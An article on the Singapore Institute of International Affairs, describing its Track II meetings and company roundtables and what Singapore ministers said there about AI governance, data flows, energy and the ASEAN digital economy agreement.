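# The Singapore Institute of International Affairs' ASEAN and Asia Forum and technology dialogues

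## The institute, its meetings and the regional rules they discuss

The Singapore Institute of International Affairs (SIIA) is a non-profit think tank, founded in 1962, that studies the politics and economics of Southeast Asia and runs meetings where ministers, officials, company executives and researchers discuss them. Most of its work concerns the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which has had eleven member states since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. Its programme mostly covers trade, great-power rivalry, energy and the environment. It also does a smaller amount of work on digital policy, which recently expanded to include artificial intelligence.

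That line goes back some years. The web page for SIIA's main conference, the ASEAN and Asia Forum, still links to digests of digital-economy news from 2019 and to a 2022 series called "Charting ASEAN's Digital Future", which covered data centres, inadequate rules and the risk that the region's digital systems would splinter. Of the eight newest items on the page in November 2026, only one was about AI. It was a *Business Times* article on a shared AI ecosystem for Singapore, the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor and Indonesia's Riau Islands. The others were about energy and jobs, green investment, Myanmar, smoke haze, youth employment and the risks that large economies pose to small ones.

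Simon Tay, an associate professor of law, chairs the institute. Its council includes people from business and universities, among them Quah Ley Hoon of the property investor CapitaLand Investment and Selina Ho of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy. SIIA calls itself independent and is not an arm of any ministry, but it works close to government. Singapore ministers are the main attraction at its conferences, which companies sponsor, and its 2026 series of company roundtables, the Competitiveness Commission, contributed to a government economic review. The institute described its purpose as "to nudge policy change through dialogue and collective action" in a 2025 media release, *ASEAN & Asia must do more amid a global storm*.

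### Track II diplomacy in a bloc that decides by consensus

SIIA calls part of this work "Track II" diplomacy. Researchers, business people and others discuss the same questions that governments negotiate in official, or Track I, diplomacy, but they cannot make binding commitments as governments can. Serving officials often also take part in a private capacity. In 1988 SIIA and institutes from Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand founded a standing network for these discussions, ASEAN-ISIS (the ASEAN Institutes of Strategic and International Studies).

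Much of the demand for such a network comes from the way ASEAN makes decisions. Its charter makes consultation and consensus the basic rule, so a majority cannot simply outvote a member that objects. A government that makes a formal proposal therefore risks a visible refusal, and the other governments have to take a position before they know how it would affect them. A think tank can raise the same idea at an unofficial meeting with little risk. Officials there learn who objects and why, and the idea's backers can then revise it or drop it without anyone losing face. Ministries with few specialists also get some analysis they would otherwise have to do themselves.

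The best-known precedent is the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security body that includes the United States and China. In 1991 ASEAN-ISIS recommended that ASEAN use its annual meetings with outside powers for a regional political and security dialogue. ASEAN's leaders took up the idea the following year, and the Regional Forum first met in 1994. ASEAN-ISIS shares the credit, because Japan's foreign minister made a similar proposal in 1991 and several other governments were also pressing for such a dialogue.

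Consensus also limits what Track II can do. Any member government can still block a recommendation that researchers support. And an institute whose usefulness depends on ministers attending its meetings has some reason not to embarrass them. Its meetings are probably better suited to refining ideas that governments will already consider than to forcing unwelcome ones.

### The meeting formats

The ASEAN and Asia Forum is the largest and most public of SIIA's meetings on the region's economy. It is held on one day each year and includes conversations with ministers as well as panels of executives, diplomats and academics. Earlier forums featured Goh Chok Tong, a former prime minister of Singapore; Muhyiddin Yassin, a former deputy prime minister of Malaysia; and a minister from Myanmar.

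The 18th Forum, on 3 August 2026, opened with the launch of the Competitiveness Commission's public report, according to SIIA's media release, *ASEAN's Competitiveness in an Era of Turmoil and Transformation*. Two Singapore ministers then held keynote dialogues: Chan Chun Sing, the defence minister and coordinating minister for public services, and Jeffrey Siow, the transport minister and second minister for finance. People from the institute asked the questions, Quah in the first dialogue and Tay in the second. Thailand's vice minister of commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, addressed one of the three panels.

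Most speakers on the first two panels came from business. On the first, speakers from the port operator PSA Singapore, the chemicals company Evonik and the rating agency Moody's discussed how diverging regulations and economic security concerns redirect investment. On the second, speakers from Swift, which runs a messaging network for banks, the energy and urban developer Sembcorp and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank discussed whether companies would keep choosing Southeast Asia as a production base amid tariffs, energy disruption and shipping shocks. The speakers on the third panel, which covered rules and partnerships, were the Thai vice minister, a former South Korean vice minister, a Vietnamese academic, Australia's ambassador to ASEAN and the head of an international association of economists.

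The Forum does not adopt resolutions. It results in a media release, press coverage and a downloadable summary, such as SIIA's *Conference Highlights* for the 16th edition. SIIA published the summary of the 18th edition on 28 October 2026, almost three months after the event. The summaries are SIIA's own selections from a full day of talks, so they are better evidence of what the organisers thought important than of what the audience disputed.

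A minister also speaks to SIIA's business and policy audience at the Year Opener, held at the start of the calendar year. The event is useful to outsiders mainly for showing how that minister framed the year ahead. Singapore's ministries commonly publish ministers' prepared speeches, so an address can leave a fuller record than a panel.

SIIA's closed-door roundtables, by contrast, are by invitation, and participants can speak more freely because outsiders will see only a summary, if anything. The Competitiveness Commission's report drew on roundtables and interviews with multinational companies, other business leaders and policymakers, and the public sees only the report. At the 17th Forum, in 2025, officials and experts from South Korea and several ASEAN economies met in a private session of the Asian Council of Economic Policy. SIIA's release gave their conclusions in one sentence, which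 said that the region needs innovation and reform to find new sources of growth. Outsiders can't tell from that who argued for what, or whether a government later acted on anything said there.

SIIA has coordinated the ASEAN Think Tanks Summit every year since 2024, and the third took place in 2026. The participating think tanks aim to produce a set of policy recommendations for ASEAN, which gives the summit the clearest intended audience of the four formats. This also makes it the closest to classic Track II work, while the Forum is more like a business conference that ministers attend.

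### The Forum's growth and its themes

SIIA counted over 260 participants at the 16th Forum, about 300 at the 17th on 5 August 2025 and more than 320 at the 18th in 2026. The event's general page has an older figure of "more than 200". Growth of this size is plausible, but the figures are too round to give a precise growth rate, and they do not all describe the same group. The 2025 figure refers to corporate leaders based in Singapore who came to meet policymakers, while the 2026 figure includes policymakers, diplomats and experts.

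The Forum's subjects changed less than its titles did. The 16th Forum, "Integration and Connectivity Amid Global Shifts", discussed closer cooperation within ASEAN and with outside partners. The 17th, "The Global Future and Challenges Ahead", followed the American tariff announcements of April 2025. Its speakers included ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, and Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan. The practical subjects were the special economic zone that Singapore shares with Johor, regional carbon markets and the ASEAN Power Grid, a plan to connect the members' electricity networks. The 18th, "Power, Rules and Competitiveness amidst Turmoil and Transformation", returned to tariffs, supply chains and energy, with more attention to whether small states can keep their freedom to choose.

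Technology is a minor topic in this programme. The word "digital" does not appear in the 2025 release. The 2026 release lists digital trade alongside food security and green trade, and in it Chan singles out data, along with energy and finance. Neither release mentions AI by name, and no 2026 panel had it in its title. Speakers may well have discussed AI, but SIIA did not present it as a main result of either day.

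### The ASEAN AI Guide and the digital economy agreement

When AI does come up at these meetings, two regional documents form the background. One is voluntary and specific to AI, and the other is a binding agreement on the digital economy that covers AI among many other subjects.

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. It is addressed mainly to organisations that design, develop or deploy AI for commercial purposes, and it rests on seven principles:

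- transparency and explainability
- fairness and equity
- security and safety
- robustness and reliability
- human-centricity
- privacy and data governance
- accountability and integrity

The practical advice falls under four headings. A firm should first decide who within it is responsible for its AI systems. It should then decide how much human involvement each kind of decision needs, based on how likely the system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. A tool that recommends films can run by itself, while one that helps diagnose patients needs a person to make the final decision. The firm should also manage its data and models throughout their working life, with testing and monitoring. Finally, it should tell users when and how it uses AI and give them a way to respond. Much of this follows a framework Singapore had already published for its own companies.

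In 2025 ASEAN extended the guidance to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and to risks such as false output, deepfakes and intellectual property infringement. The Guide remains voluntary and creates no regulator or penalty, although national law may still apply. Because it is voluntary, eleven states with very different legal systems can easily agree on it. Its effect is hard to measure, since firms do not have to report whether they follow it.

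The ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) has more legal weight. Negotiations began in September 2023. When they concluded, the chair of the senior economic officials' meeting looked forward to a signing in November, in a statement issued by ASEAN (2026). According to MLex's *ASEAN concludes negotiations on digital-economy deal* (2026), the agreement covers digital trade and e-commerce, data governance and privacy, digital identity, electronic payments, online safety and cybersecurity, competition policy and AI.

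Ministers signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026, but as of December 2026 it is not yet in force. It is ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy and will replace a 2019 e-commerce agreement. DEFA will take effect 180 days after the signing, according to a release that day from Singapore's Ministry of Energy, Trade and Industry, reported in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026). That is 13 May 2027, somewhat later than the "early 2027" in the newspaper's headline.

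Domestic procedures could complicate the timetable. In March 2026, BusinessWorld quoted a Philippine trade official as saying that member countries would have to approve the text and that the Philippines would have to ratify it. The agreement also lets members move at different speeds after it takes effect. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, told reporters that members who are ready can start on a particular initiative and others can join later. A few countries might, for example, free up data flows in one sector, subject to safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. ASEAN's charter already permits such flexible participation in economic commitments if all members first agree to it. As a result, a company may face different conditions in different ASEAN markets for years, which is one of the problems common rules are meant to solve.

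Firms will probably notice the agreement's effects outside AI first. Gan named digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents as possible early projects. All three would lower the cost of selling across borders, but none would govern how people build or use AI systems. AI tools may still benefit indirectly from clearer rules on moving data.

*Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026) reports that policymakers hope successful implementation of DEFA will lift the region's digital economy to as much as US$2 trillion by 2030, about twice the level on current trends. A report by Google, Temasek and Bain & Company, which the Singapore ministry cited, put the digital economy at US$368 billion in 2026 and above US$1 trillion only by 2035. If both use the same measure, reaching US$2 trillion by 2030 would require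 the digital economy to grow more than fivefold in four years.

Singapore will chair ASEAN during the agreement's first months. The chair rotates in alphabetical order, and Thailand follows in 2028, as The Star's *Asean can better shape outcomes, manage shocks when it works together* (2026) explained. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong received the chair's gavel from President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines on 17 November 2026, and Tham (2026), in *Singapore to prioritise deeper integration and wider partnerships as ASEAN chair*, reported the theme for 2027 as "Deeper Integration, Wider Partnerships". Wong's aims include a single ASEAN market and closer energy and digital links, according to CNA's *Singapore to push for single ASEAN market, closer energy and digital links* (2026). The chair hosts the summits and strongly influences the agenda, but it still needs consensus. In 2027, the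 ministers SIIA can most easily invite will also be running ASEAN's meetings.

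## What ministers said about AI and data at the Forum and the Year Opener

The 13th Forum, on 9 September 2021, included a panel on digital policy called "Advancing Digitalisation in ASEAN and Asia". A minister answered a question about AI agents at the Forum four years later. The 2021 panel had speakers from Google, the ride-hailing and delivery company Grab, and Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, which also helped sponsor the event. They discussed internet access, skills and common standards. SIIA's *Seeking Recovery amid COVID-19* (2021) reports that ASEAN gained 40 million internet users in 2020, many of them outside the cities. Michael MacDonald of Huawei said unequal infrastructure was holding some countries back. He and Ilaria Chan of Grab added that people who get access don't necessarily know what to do with it.

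The moderator also asked about US-China rivalry, which was already disrupting semiconductor supply. All three panellists were optimistic that the digital economy would grow anyway, since both powers had an interest in talking. In 2025 Singapore's foreign minister was much more pessimistic about the rivalry.

### Balakrishnan on agentic AI

Vivian Balakrishnan's dialogue with Tay at the 17th Forum, on 5 August 2025, was mostly about tariffs, the weakness of the United Nations, Myanmar and the fighting on the Thai-Cambodian border. AI came up briefly as one of several technologies Singapore had to prepare its workers for. It came up again in the last audience question, when Shu Ting of Moody's Ratings asked how ready ASEAN and Singapore were for the opportunities and risks of agentic AI.

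Balakrishnan (2025) described agentic AI in *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan’s Keynote Dialogue* as software that can take an instruction, break the task into parts, look for more information, reorder its goals and then carry out transactions for the user. While a chatbot might draft a letter for a person to send, an agent could also send it, book the meeting it proposes and pay the deposit.

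He called himself a technophile and compared AI to an accelerating bullet train, but he started with the dangers. He said the contest between the United States and China was so stark that both would put getting ahead before safety, which he considered a direct risk to humanity. Neither side can easily slow down to test its systems when it fears the other will pull ahead.

Under mutually assured destruction, neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Balakrishnan argued that this deterrence depends on human psychology, because leaders have to judge what their opponents fear and hope for, and recoil from exterminating human beings. But hypersonic missiles and swarms of drones make it impossible to keep "a human finger on every trigger", especially in defence. As armed forces hand more decisions to AI, they lose the human reactions that have restrained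 them, and he did not believe anyone could write all of those reactions into code.

It is hard to dispute that defences against drone swarms need automation. It is less certain that this automation would lead to nuclear war, because a government can let software shoot down drones and still reserve the decision to launch nuclear weapons for its leaders. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Human control reduces the danger he described, but automated systems could still give leaders false information about an attack or escalate a conventional fight before anyone has time to think.

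Balakrishnan also expected limits on such weapons to be very hard to negotiate, again because both powers want to get ahead. The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva largely support his view. Governments have discussed the subject there for more than a decade and adopted a set of guiding principles in 2019, but they have not reached a binding agreement.

### AI diffusion and the personal liability of officials

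In the rest of his answer, Balakrishnan said he did not expect Singapore to produce the most advanced AI, which he thought would come from Silicon Valley, Beijing, Shenzhen and parts of Europe. For a country's economy and society, he said, "it is the rate of AI diffusion that counts", meaning how quickly ordinary firms and public services take up the tools. He wanted Singapore to adopt AI early and in every industry.

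He said government officials may use AI as they would use a spell check, without having to disclose it. But he holds each of them "personally, absolutely liable for any mistakes made", and they cannot blame the tool. They are expected to know its limits and check what it produces.

This rule is simple and gives officials a good reason to be careful, but it fits drafting tools better than the agents Shu Ting asked about. An official can read a draft before sending it, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone looks at the result. Balakrishnan himself noted that human drivers and self-driving cars react to each other repeatedly, in ways that can become unpredictable. He didn't say how personal liability would work when an official could not reasonably have foreseen an agent's actions.

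His last example was lost passports. A Singaporean abroad used to have to make a police report, go to the embassy and wait for a special printed document. Video calls and Singpass, the national digital identity, should make this much simpler, but only if other governments recognise a digital certificate of identity, so Singapore has to negotiate with its partners and help develop standards. This was about as close as he came to addressing the ASEAN half of the question, as the rest of his answer was about the great powers and Singapore.

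SIIA's media release left all of this out. Its summary of Balakrishnan's session covered his three "Rs" for Singapore's response to a changing world: reform of international organisations, regionalism in ASEAN and reinforcement of Singapore's own competitiveness. The omission is understandable because the dialogue was mainly about trade and diplomacy, but readers of the release alone would not know that a minister had discussed AI at the Forum. Balakrishnan has continued to discuss AI. In October 2026, he warned at the Milken Institute Asia Summit of the risks from increasingly autonomous AI agents, according to CNA's *Singapore to push for deeper ASEAN integration, wider partnerships as bloc chair* (2026).

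### Teo and Tay at the 2026 Year Opener

AI was a much larger topic at the Year Opener on 28 January 2026, which SIIA held at the offices of the Swiss bank UBS under the title "New Year, New Order?". The guest was Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information. In SIIA's *Singapore Institute of International Affairs Year Opener 2026* (2026), she explained that Singapore had wanted to signal early that it would pursue AI for the public good, hoping to influence what companies did. She said the public sector therefore could not lag behind. "We must learn to use it and become masterful in it," she said.

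Tay's opening remarks were about Singapore's position between larger powers. He called the country a hub and, "where possible, a rule-shaper or path finder". He said it should stay open to all sides and be trusted by as many as possible. The words "where possible" matter because a city-state can't dictate terms to American or Chinese developers. It can write practical guidance early and hope that others copy it, as ASEAN largely did with its AI Guide.

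The third speaker SIIA quoted, Patricia Quek of UBS, also sits on the institute's council. She said UBS chose Singapore for its first and largest "AI and Transformation Factory" and now has five AI hubs around the world. The release contains little detail on policy. Teo gave a much fuller account of her thinking on 17 June 2026 at the Asia Economic Summit in Jakarta, which was not an SIIA event.

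### Teo's case for adoption and her definition of sovereignty

In *Keynote Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the Asia Economic Summit*, delivered in Jakarta, Teo (2026) listed five things a region needs for widespread use of AI: infrastructure, skills in organisations and the workforce, involvement across society, supportive laws, and international cooperation. She thought Southeast Asia was doing well on all five, and expected data centre capacity to more than triple between 2025 and 2030. She also mentioned SEA-LION, a free, open-source language model for the region's languages with over 200,000 downloads, and a project by young Indonesians that predicts floods and sends warnings by text message.

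She preferred to regulate AI through principles rather than detailed rules while the science is still changing. Existing law can cover some harms, such as discrimination at work caused by a faulty AI tool. Governments may have to update other laws, for example to deal with AI-generated material in elections.

She then named two things that could go wrong. One was a narrow idea of AI sovereignty, in which a country tries to own everything from the chips to the applications. Few countries could afford this, she said, and many have other priorities, such as health care and ageing populations. Teo proposed three goals instead:

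- the ability to use and govern AI for the public good
- the freedom to choose suppliers and partners, and on what terms
- a base of research institutions, developers, investors and demanding users at home

In the panel discussion that followed, Teo (2026) argued that a government that uses AI itself is better informed about what rules to make, while one that has to rely on what others tell it may find its ability to govern AI in question (*Panel Discussion Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Economic Summit*). This is a practical reason for the "masterful" public sector she had called for at the Year Opener. She also said that governments and companies buying AI should compare performance, price, and security and resilience, and give less weight to whether a product comes from "country A or country B".

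This is sensible advice for most purchases, but it is harder to follow for the most advanced models. A supplier's location determines which government can restrict its exports or demand access to its data, so origin is part of security and resilience. Teo partly allowed for this when she told companies to ask what they would do if a service became unavailable and whether they could switch quickly. But if nearly all the best systems come from the two countries that Balakrishnan described as locked in a race, a buyer who wants to switch may have few alternatives.

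### Data rules and labels for AI applications

Teo also worried about restrictions on data. Companies that operate in several countries need to combine information about their customers and suppliers, and small ones often cannot afford to comply with different rules in each market. She accepted that some restrictions are necessary to protect personal data, sensitive data and national security.

DEFA, the regional digital agreement, is meant to help, but Teo said it leaves much to do. She compared it to an air services agreement between two countries, which allows flights but doesn't ensure that an aircraft's door fits the boarding bridge or that its landing system is compatible with air traffic control. Similarly, DEFA sets out how the digital economies should interact, but officials still have to work out the mechanisms for moving data. They can build on ASEAN's existing data management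 framework and its model contract clauses for companies that exchange data across borders.

She also asked whether people can trust AI products. People assume that somebody has tested the sprinklers in a building or the brakes in a car, but they cannot be sure that anyone has tested the AI applications millions of people use. Her ministry was therefore talking to developers about labels, similar to nutrition labels, that would tell users what an application is for and what they should not use it for. The scheme would probably be voluntary at first, and she wanted to know whether other ASEAN countries would find it useful. Such a label could stop someone from relying on a general chatbot for medical doses. It would protect users less from an application that fails at the task its label recommends, unless someone independent has tested the application.

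Teo promised three lines of work for Singapore's year as ASEAN chair in 2027. Singapore would bring more small firms, workers and governments together to use AI better. It would invest more in shared resources such as language models, governance toolkits and training programmes. It would also strengthen arrangements for moving data across borders and bring members' approaches to AI governance closer together. She gave no targets or budget for this work.

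### Data as a "commanding height" at the 18th Forum

Seven weeks later, at the 18th Forum on 3 August 2026, defence minister Chan Chun Sing also spoke about data. He said security consists of physical security, economic security and cohesion at home. According to SIIA, he named energy, finance and data as the "three commanding heights of the new economy", using an old term for the sectors on which the rest of an economy depends. He said other economic activity would follow if ASEAN worked on those three.

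Chan argued for sharing data when an audience member asked how ASEAN could keep a stable, rules-based environment for business. Devaraj (2026) reports in *ASEAN countries should share data to propel regional economic growth* that he called data "the new lubricant for the future economy" and contrasted it with oil. A barrel of oil can't be used again once one country burns it, but many countries can use the same data, and combining data from different places can lead to new insights and products. Chan considered ASEAN's data especially rich because its population is so varied, but he left open whether its governments could resist "data protectionism".

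The comparison with oil is partly right, since copying data does not use it up. But the gains from sharing data can still be very uneven. If a hospital in one country contributes patient records and a company in another turns them into a profitable product, both may benefit, but hardly equally, and the patients bear the risk of a leak. A government may also restrict data for reasons that have little to do with protecting local firms, some of which Teo had acknowledged in Jakarta. The word "protectionism" makes all restrictions sound like bad economics.

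Chan made similar arguments about energy and finance. ASEAN wants a fully integrated electricity grid by 2045, and he pointed to the existing project that carries power from Laos through Thailand and Malaysia to Singapore. He said a larger grid could lower costs for everyone if governments could overcome domestic political obstacles. He also wanted capital to move more easily, without a common currency, and saw "very little technical reason" why ASEAN could not manage it. All three of his examples require governments to give up some control over something they consider strategic, and technology is seldom the main obstacle.

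His remarks about Singapore itself were blunter. See (2026), in *Singapore, Asean have to be proactive to stay relevant in volatile world*, quoted him as saying that investors come for the country's ability to deliver and to connect with the rest of the world, not for its small domestic market. Without relevance and bargaining power, he said, Singapore could expect others to squeeze it.

### Siow on retraining and Kirida on starting with a few countries

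Jeffrey Siow, the transport minister, was more concerned with workers. He argued that a small population can be an advantage because the government can spend more on training each person, and train them faster and more intensively. Ng (2026) notes in *Singapore needs to redouble resources on reskilling to overcome smaller population* that Singapore merged its skills and employment agencies on 1 July 2026. Siow also expected younger Singaporeans to change jobs more often than their parents did, according to CNA's *Singapore must prepare workers for more job changes and continuous retraining* (2026). He called energy the country's biggest constraint, ahead of people.

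Siow also said that trade now means being at the centre of data flows as well as moving goods. His model was PSA, the Singapore port operator, which can redirect ships and containers to other ports in its network when one is disrupted. He wanted Singapore to move from being a place goods and services pass through to directing where they go. This fits awkwardly with Chan's appeal for sharing, because a neighbouring country might reasonably ask whether sharing its data would mainly strengthen Singapore's position as the hub. Tay's answer at the Forum was that the relationship is not zero-sum, and that Singapore benefits when ASEAN becomes more competitive. That may well be true of the total gains, but it doesn't settle how countries would divide them.

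The Thai vice minister of commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, suggested a way around some of these disagreements. She listed digital trade among several areas for practical cooperation and, by SIIA's account, thought a small group of ASEAN members could start and the rest could join later. Balakrishnan had made a similar argument in 2025 under the name "flexible multilateralism". He called consensus in ASEAN "sometimes a straitjacket" and wanted willing countries to be able to move ahead without ASEAN abandoning consensus. The disadvantage is that the first countries will probably write the rules, and those that join later will have to accept them or reopen the argument.

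The published accounts of the day barely mention AI. Devaraj's report of Chan's answers covers data, energy and finance. CNA listed AI among the keywords for a video report, but the description of Abdul Rohim (2026), in *Singapore and ASEAN*, mentions only the energy grid, financial links and data networks. The fullest records are CNA's recordings of both ministers' dialogues, which SIIA (2026) lists on its event page. The Forum's donors included the data-centre operator Equinix, Grab and the bank-messaging network Swift. All three have an interest in data moving easily across borders, but that alone is not evidence that they influenced what anyone said.

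### Shared priorities and different fears

The ministers broadly agreed on what Southeast Asia should do with technology. Balakrishnan and Teo thought the region should concentrate on using AI well and leave others to compete to build the most advanced models. Teo and Chan wanted data to move more freely. Teo, Chan and Siow were worried about energy, and Teo explicitly linked this to AI, warning in Jakarta that data centres might not get enough power.

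The ministers differed more over what could go wrong. Balakrishnan was the only one who talked about war and risks to humanity as a whole. Teo worried about untested products, costly data rules and governments that waste money trying to own everything. Chan worried that Singapore would become irrelevant, and Siow that workers would not adapt quickly enough. Oddly, Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, spoke about automated weapons, while Chan, the defence minister, spoke about data as a source of growth. These differences are partly due to the questions they were asked. Chan's questioner asked about the business environment, and Balakrishnan might not have discussed military AI if Shu Ting had not asked about agents.

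The agreement is also weak evidence of views across ASEAN. Balakrishnan, Teo, Chan and Siow belong to the same cabinet, so one would expect them to have similar policies. Kirida was the only one from another government, and digital trade was one item in her list. Chan would find it harder to persuade governments that want to keep data at home. Vietnam, for instance, has required some companies to store certain user data in the country. An academic from Vietnam's Diplomatic Academy spoke on the third panel in 2026, but SIIA did not quote her in its release.

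## Company roundtables and the reports drawn from them

Data-storage rules like Vietnam's also worried the companies that SIIA consulted in private. Since late 2021, the institute has held three rounds of sponsored, closed-door talks with executives and officials and published a report with its own analysis of each round. The 2022 and 2023 reports covered the region's digital economy, and the 2026 report covered Singapore's competitiveness.

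In the foreword to Wau and Kong's *Building a Digital-Green ASEAN* (2023), the second of the reports, Tay recalls that SIIA took up the digital economy during the pandemic, when it served as the think tank for a task force of officials and business leaders on Singapore's recovery. He writes that SIIA follows trends in technology but is "not, as such, specialized in technology or the digital economy". The institute's profile at the back of the same report lists ASEAN's digital economy as a speciality. These statements can both be true if the speciality is policy. SIIA's staff know how ASEAN governments negotiate but depend on others to explain the technology, so their choice of companies to consult matters a good deal.

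### "Charting ASEAN's Digital Future" (2022)

SIIA held three roundtables and conducted interviews for the first report between November 2021 and April 2022. The second roundtable, "The Future is Data", took place on 1 March 2022 and dealt with moving data across borders. According to SIIA's *Digital Roundtable 2* (2022), Tay and Jessica Wau, the institute's deputy director for ASEAN, moderated a discussion among senior people from the public and private sectors. The notice lists the sponsors but does not name the participants or report their views.

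The report followed on 1 June 2022. In its media release, SIIA (2022) said the region needed four things:

- interoperability, so that rules and systems in different countries work together even if they are not identical
- regulatory certainty, so that companies know what a rule requires and can plan around it
- capacity building, mainly digital skills for small firms
- sustainability, which covers both the energy data centres use and the people digitalisation leaves behind

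The first two matter, for example, to an insurer with customers in Singapore and Indonesia. As Wau and Kong described the rules in 2023, Singapore lets a company send personal data abroad if the data will have at least equal protection there. Indonesia had relaxed its restrictions for most private companies in 2019, but it still required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep their data in the country. If the insurer wants to train one fraud-detection system on all its claims, it can move the Singapore records to Jakarta but not the Indonesian records to Singapore. If it then expands to Vietnam and has to store data there too, it can no longer bring all its records together in one country. A large insurer can pay for extra servers and lawyers, but a start-up may stay out of one of the markets.

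According to the Tech For Good Institute's *The Emerging Policy Challenges to ASEAN's Digital Future*, the report's other concerns included poor infrastructure outside the cities and the danger that US-China rivalry would split digital systems into incompatible blocs. The institute, which Grab helped to found, agreed with SIIA's findings.

Companies were still making the same complaint about data three years later. The Singapore FinTech Association's *Data Without Borders* (2025) gives the example of a payment app in Singapore that could not verify a bank account in Thailand without good data connections. DEFA should eventually help, but SIIA can't take much credit for it, because ASEAN decided to study such an agreement in October 2021, a month before SIIA began its roundtables. The 2022 report supported work that governments had already begun.

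### "Building a Digital-Green ASEAN" (2023)

Wau and Janessa Kong, a policy analyst at SIIA, wrote the second report after more roundtables and interviews between September 2022 and April 2023. They also made research trips to Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam. The report's appendix lists more than 60 organisations, including ministries, technology companies, banks and research institutes, but no trade union, consumer group or environmental organisation.

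Wau and Kong report many of the participants' concerns without naming who raised them. Businesses in Thailand, for instance, doubted whether the government could complete some large regional projects on schedule. Few companies would want to say that in public about a ministry they work with, so they probably would not have raised it at an open conference. But a reader can't tell how many companies had this doubt.

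The report's main argument links data centres, electricity and data rules. Digital services need data centres, which by a conservative estimate already used nearly 1% of the world's electricity. Singapore had 60% of the region's data centre capacity, but in 2019 it stopped allowing new data centres, and investors turned to Indonesia and Malaysia. When Singapore reopened applications, it asked for a "power usage effectiveness" below 1.3. This is a data centre's total power use divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment, so at 1.3 a centre uses 0.3 units of power on cooling and other overheads for every unit that reaches the equipment.

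Efficiency gains are limited, so operators also need clean power. Wau and Kong found that renewable energy certificates were expensive, long-term contracts with power producers were inflexible, and the region had no established market in good carbon credits. They therefore wanted ASEAN to connect its electricity grids, so that countries with plenty of hydropower or sun could sell power to those with less.

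They then argued that if every country requires data to be stored locally, companies have to build or rent more facilities than they need, which uses more energy. On this view, letting data move more freely would cut emissions as well as costs.

That step is weaker than the others. Wau and Kong give no estimate of how many data centres exist because of storage rules. Much of the electricity goes into processing, which a company needs wherever its servers are. Consolidation would save some electricity, since large centres usually have lower overheads than small ones. But a large centre running on Indonesian coal power could easily emit more than two smaller ones on cleaner grids.

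On their trips, Wau and Kong heard four reasons why governments restrict data: privacy, national security, fear of losing control over data, and fear that open flows would hurt local businesses. They wrote that governments should not dismiss these worries, but that open flows would bring greater long-term benefits than protection. They again gave no calculation to support this. Their evidence on ASEAN's existing tools is more useful. The bloc's data management framework and model contract clauses are voluntary, and their use "appears to be low at best". Officials could build on these tools to put DEFA into practice, as Teo suggested in Jakarta three years later.

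The ten recommendations fall into three groups:

- Companies should digitalise their supply chains, which would also help them track their suppliers' emissions, and make data centres greener.
- Officials in charge of digital policy should let data cross borders with safeguards, align the standards in their digital and green trade agreements, and put the two subjects together on ASEAN's agenda.
- Governments and businesses more widely should connect carbon markets, build a regional renewable power grid, allow trials of new technology under relaxed rules, train workers, and promote greener habits online.

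Most of these suggestions give a general direction, without a deadline or a cost. Outsiders can check only a few, including the suggestion that DEFA might include a green chapter. When negotiators finished the agreement in 2026, MLex's list of the agreement's main subjects included AI but nothing on the environment.

### AI as a climate tool

The 2023 report has a two-paragraph section on AI in its chapter on digital solutions to environmental problems. Wau and Kong suggest that AI could help farmers monitor soil, support conservation work, and help scientists turn very large climate data sets into advice for policymakers. They mention that people do not yet fully trust AI, but they do not discuss bias, safety or who should be responsible for its mistakes. The report also does not discuss ChatGPT, which had come out about six months earlier.

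The main figure in the section is an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 4% in 2030. That is 2.4 billion tonnes, as much as Australia, Canada and Japan together would emit that year. Wau and Kong do not say who paid for the estimate. Microsoft, which sells AI, commissioned it and later helped to fund the SIIA report that quoted it. This doesn't make the figure wrong, but a reader would want to know. The estimate is a projection of what AI might do in farming, water, energy and transport. PwC's British firm published it in 2019, before the recent boom in generative AI greatly increased the demand for computing.

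Two smaller errors suggest that Tay was right to be modest about SIIA's expertise. Wau and Kong write that software from Google and its AI company DeepMind cut a Google data centre's electricity use by 40%, but the DeepMind article they cite gives that figure for the cooling bill, which is only part of the total. They also credit Huawei with a "Farm to Fork Strategy", which is the name of a European Union food policy. Neither error affects the recommendations, but both make a technology company's product or programme look more impressive than it was.

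### The Competitiveness Commission

By 2026, discussion of AI at SIIA's company meetings was mainly about jobs and investment. The institute held the Competitiveness Commission's roundtables in association with the government's Economic Strategy Review. The review had five committees to plan Singapore's economic strategy for the next five to ten years, according to Rajah & Tann's *Building a Future-Ready Economy* (2026). SIIA passed on what it heard to Committee 1, on global competitiveness.

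A series of four corporate roundtables contributed to this work. At the second, companies discussed business costs, special economic zones and closer links with ASEAN, including compatible digital systems and regulations. They also discussed how regional and global headquarters viewed Singapore as AI changed their businesses and growth slowed. Indiplomacy, which republished SIIA's account, reported that members of the review would join the next session. This would let companies speak directly to people writing the government's recommendations, rather than reach them through a published report.

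The public report that opened the 18th Forum, "Tested Through Turmoil: Advancing Singapore's Competitiveness with ASEAN", made 12 recommendations. SIIA's release, *Singapore's Competitiveness Depends on Deepening Links with ASEAN*, listed stronger engagement with multinationals on AI adoption, more apprenticeships and work-based learning, and possible rules for "fractional employment", in which a person divides their working time among several employers. The institute also proposed help with the costs of disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

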